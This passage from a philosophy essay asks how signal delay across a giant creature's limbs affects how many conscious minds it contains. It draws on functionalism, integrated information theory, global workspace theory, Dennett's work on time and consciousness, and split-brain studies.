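The two middle figures for humans come from *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024), which attributes the 100 ms to the sum of many smaller delays, including delays of milliseconds at each synapse.

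### Slow minds and late messages

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, a creature that ran a million times slower than a human could still have the same experiences, as long as all its processes slowed down together, leaving its delay ratio unchanged.

Schwitzgebel relies on this idea in his reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued in 2009 that consciousness requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons. Schwitzgebel accepts that Clark may be right about animals on Earth. But he imagines long-lived aliens the size of planets, whose signals take hours to travel between parts of the mind. If they behaved much like humans, he thinks we would be unjustified in denying that they are conscious because they are slow. Delays of hours are realistic at that size, since a nerve signal at 100 m/s would need about 35 hours to cross a body as wide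 as the Earth.

This reply works for a creature that is slow throughout. It doesn't settle what happens to a supersquid whose limbs keep thinking at their old speed while the distances between them grow. A limb might then act before it receives signals from the others, which changes the pattern of causes and effects.

*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and communicates with 200 robots on the ground. Aleph and the robots can all think. If the signals between them are "swift and thick", with direct access to the centres that control thought and movement, there is one mind in 201 places. If the signals carry little and each receiver has to interpret them first, there are 201 minds.

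In one of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's examples, a robot plans to pick one flower while Aleph sends it a plan to pick another. Each plan has a strength, say 3.4 for the robot's and 2.6 for Aleph's, and the robot follows the stronger plan, wherever it came from. They assume that signals cross the gaps without meaningful delay. Delay would matter if Aleph had to see the flowers through the robot's cameras before it could plan, and the robot acted after 200 ms. From an orbit 400 km up, a round trip takes about 3 ms, so a plan from Aleph with a strength of 5 would arrive in time and the robot would follow it. From 36,000 km, where many communications satellites orbit, the round trip takes 240 ms, so the robot would already have picked its own flower when Aleph's stronger plan arrived.

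With enough delay, the robots would make all urgent decisions alone but could still share memories and long-term plans with Aleph. The system would act as one mind over hours and as 201 over fractions of a second, and functionalism has no rule for counting the minds in such a case. If the robots instead waited for Aleph every time, the pattern of influence would stay the same but run more slowly, and a functionalist could still count one mind.

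### When the limbs can manage alone

Longer delays favour limbs that can do more on their own, and two replies to Schwitzgebel suggest that this could leave the creature as a whole without consciousness. The first, which the philosopher David Chalmers raised in correspondence without endorsing it, is that a being may be conscious only if its abilities come mainly from how its parts interact and not from what each part can do alone. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a mammoth that two tiny people control from inside by talking to each other. He agrees that it's plausible to deny that the mammoth as a whole is conscious, but thinks the United States is too different for the same conclusion to follow, because it has hundreds of millions of parts and they exchange far more information.

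A stretched supersquid would become more like the two-seater mammoth if each limb learned to cope alone. But each limb contains only about a thousandth of the brain. If delay isolated the limbs before they had grown, the result might be a thousand simple creatures, or no conscious creature at all.

In the second reply, a 2015 paper, François Kammerer proposed that a whole is not conscious if it seems conscious only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about it. This rule doesn't exclude a supersquid with simple limbs. But with long delays, each limb would need its own picture of what the supersquid was doing and what it wanted. If the limbs were conscious of that picture and the supersquid couldn't function without it, only the limbs would be conscious under Kammerer's rule.

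In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) calls Kammerer's rule the best defence he has seen of the view that conscious beings can't have conscious parts. But he objects that the rule can make experience depend on irrelevant details. He imagines Leo, who processes video of a deep-sea trench for a conscious group. One day Leo feels depressed and carries on only because he thinks of the group. On one reading of the rule, the group stops consciously seeing the trench that day, although Leo processes the video exactly as before. Kammerer could require a stronger kind of dependence, but Schwitzgebel suspects that hardly anything would then meet the condition.

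### Integrated information

In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Integrated information is, loosely, the information the whole system generates beyond what its parts generate separately. Tegmark (2015) writes in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* that, under this theory, if a system can be divided into nearly independent parts, those parts would feel like separate conscious entities.

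Tononi adds a rule called exclusion. When one integrated system contains another, only the one with more integrated information is conscious. According to Daily Ant's *philosophy phriday anty nesting and anty combination* (2019), this means that ants and their colony can't both be conscious, though the rule alone doesn't determine which is. The theory also applies exclusion to time, so a system is conscious only at the timescale on which it integrates the most information.

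Slow links could therefore leave the limbs conscious and the supersquid unconscious. Suppose two limbs are 300,000 km apart, so that a signal takes one second, and the parts within each limb affect one another every millisecond. What one limb does in the next millisecond doesn't depend on what the other is doing now. At that timescale each limb is highly integrated, but the pair is not. (One could count the light in transit as part of the system, which would keep some connection between them, though probably a weak one.)

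In two seconds, the limbs can affect each other and receive a response. But each limb goes through 2,000 steps in that time, and treating them as a single step discards most of the detail. The pair would therefore probably integrate less information over two seconds than one limb does in a millisecond. If so, exclusion implies that there are two minds, one in each limb, instead of one. If the parts of each limb affected one another only every ten seconds, a one-second delay would matter much less, and the whole supersquid might be a single mind.

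Takahashi also cites integrated information theory, but to support his argument that a larger agent responds more slowly. The exclusion rule adds another possibility, that the parts are too fast for the mind to survive as a whole.

Exclusion depends on which system has more integrated information, so it implies an exact distance at which the supersquid would stop having a single consciousness. Moving one limb a millimetre farther could turn one conscious animal into a thousand conscious limbs, with almost no change in what any of them did. Schwitzgebel raises the same objection using elections. If a large enough election integrated more information than a human brain, all the voters would lose consciousness, and a single postal ballot could be enough to cause this.

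Tononi defends exclusion partly on grounds of simplicity, because it avoids assuming more conscious beings than necessary. Schwitzgebel answers that it's often unclear which things are necessary, especially with wholes and their parts. A hydrogen atom doesn't seem superfluous just because its proton and electron exist. A sharp boundary may be possible, even if it's strange, but the case for it is weak so far. Nobody can check the prediction for a brain, since researchers can calculate integrated information exactly only for very small systems.

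### A broadcast that arrives in time

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes that can use it, such as those for speech, memory and planning. Its supporters think the broadcast begins with "ignition", in which activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself across distant brain areas.

A sensory signal takes 300 ms to reach consciousness in humans, which gives a rough limit on how far apart the supersquid's limbs could be. If one trip at light speed were enough, the limit would be 90,000 km. If ignition needed three round trips, it would be 15,000 km. These limits assume that the supersquid works at a human pace. If its parts held information ten times as long, they could be ten times farther apart.

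The limit also depends on how long a message stays useful. A warning that a predator is about to bite is useless after a second, but news that predators live in a certain bay stays useful for years. The same limbs could therefore share one workspace for long-lasting information and have separate workspaces for urgent information.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that workspace theory has no obvious dividing line for cases where information reaches only some of a system's processes. They ask whether information is conscious if 85 per cent of the relevant processes can use it, and how many workspaces there are if some information reaches every process while some reaches only one of two groups. Delay would produce this kind of partial sharing whenever a message reached the nearby limbs in time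 but the distant ones too late.

### Experience without a finishing line

These estimates may assume too much about time. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that the brain has no place where everything comes together, and so no exact moment when a piece of information becomes conscious.

Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss an experiment in which a spot of one colour flashes briefly, followed by a spot of another colour a short distance away. People report seeing one spot that moves and changes colour partway across, before the second spot has appeared. The brain may delay the experience until it has edited the two flashes together, or people may experience the flashes separately and the brain may immediately rewrite the memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that nothing in the brain or in the person's reports could distinguish these accounts, because there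 is no definite point at which information becomes conscious.

In January 1815, British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans 15 days after British envoys had signed a peace treaty in Europe. The British Empire had both signed the treaty and fought the battle, but Dennett argues in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that there was no exact moment when it learned of the peace, since the news reached different places at different times.

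This is another reason to doubt Henson's claim that outdated information destroys a mind's unity. But Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument is most convincing over fractions of a second, when a person has no time to act on the first version of events. In a supersquid with limbs a light-minute apart, one limb could see a spot, grab it and describe it before the others heard of it, leaving a clear record of what that limb knew and when.

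Dennett and Kinsbourne's theory also doesn't determine the number of minds. In *Counting Consciousnesses* (1994), a reply to the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen, they say their argument is neutral about how many consciousnesses a normal or split brain contains. If there are two, neither has a special place where its experience comes together.

### Split brains

The closest real cases are people whose corpus callosum has been cut, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In everyday life they mostly act like anyone else. But when researchers briefly show such a patient a picture in the left side of their visual field, only the right hemisphere receives it directly. In the classic experiments, patients often said they had seen nothing, while their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out the matching object. Many researchers concluded that each hemisphere had its own consciousness.

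Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the view that split-brain surgery divides consciousness in 2017. The two patients they tested could report, in words or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, but they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

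In 2018, Lukas Volz, Michael Gazzaniga (who had worked on the early experiments) and colleagues replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other. For example, one hemisphere could move the eyes or tense a muscle, and the other could use this as a hint. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. A 2020 review by researchers from both sides left the question open. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter holds that a split-brain patient has two conscious minds in one body.

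If cueing explains the results, the two hemispheres cooperate through a slow channel that carries very little information. Anyone who considers this communication between two minds should probably say the same of supersquid limbs that exchange only occasional short messages. But the surgery removes most of the bandwidth between the hemispheres and leaves only indirect routes, so the patients don't show what delay would do by itself. A better test would slow the fibres without cutting them. Multiple sclerosis can do this by damaging myelin, but it also blocks some signals, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of delay.

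### Minds that resist counting

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think there may not always be a whole number of minds, although both sides in the split-brain dispute usually look for a whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the taste of a cake, the warmth of tea and a memory of childhood. In a typical human the bundle is neat, which they suggest may be an accident of vertebrate biology.

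Schwitzgebel and Nelson take their main argument from the philosopher Luke Roelofs. It starts with two separate brains and joins them one connection at a time until they form a single mind. The supersquid allows the reverse, because its limbs can move apart one metre at a time. The number of minds could stay the same throughout, be zero throughout, jump at an exact point, or change with no exact point. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a sudden jump is implausible when each step changes so little in how the system works. The exception they name is integrated information theory, because its mathematics always gives a whole number of minds.

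Delay could also produce minds that overlap. Suppose limbs A, B and C float in a line, each 60,000 km from the next, and two limbs can share an experience only if a signal travels between them within 300 ms. A signal takes 200 ms to get from A to B or from B to C, but 400 ms to get from A to C. B would therefore share experiences with both A and C, but A and C would not share any with each other.

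Most philosophers have assumed that minds can't overlap, and some object that nobody can imagine such an experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine it is contradictory, because a person would have to combine in one experience things that the creature doesn't experience together. Their reply answers the objection, but it doesn't show that overlapping minds can exist. Whether they can depends on whether consciousness rests on processes that come in degrees, as it does according to most scientific theories.

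They point to possible cases on Earth. The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head and have overlapping brains, can report each other's sensations but have different personalities. Octopus arms work partly independently of the head. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) discusses doubts about the usual assumption that every animal contains exactly one conscious individual.

The number of minds in such a creature would matter in practice. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask who is making a promise when the words come from one robot, and how many people die if someone destroys the whole system. Delay would make the first question harder. If one limb of a supersquid made a promise to a stranger, and another limb a light-minute away acted against it before news of the promise arrived, the stranger might not know whether the creature had broken its word or the second limb was a separate creature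 that had promised nothing.
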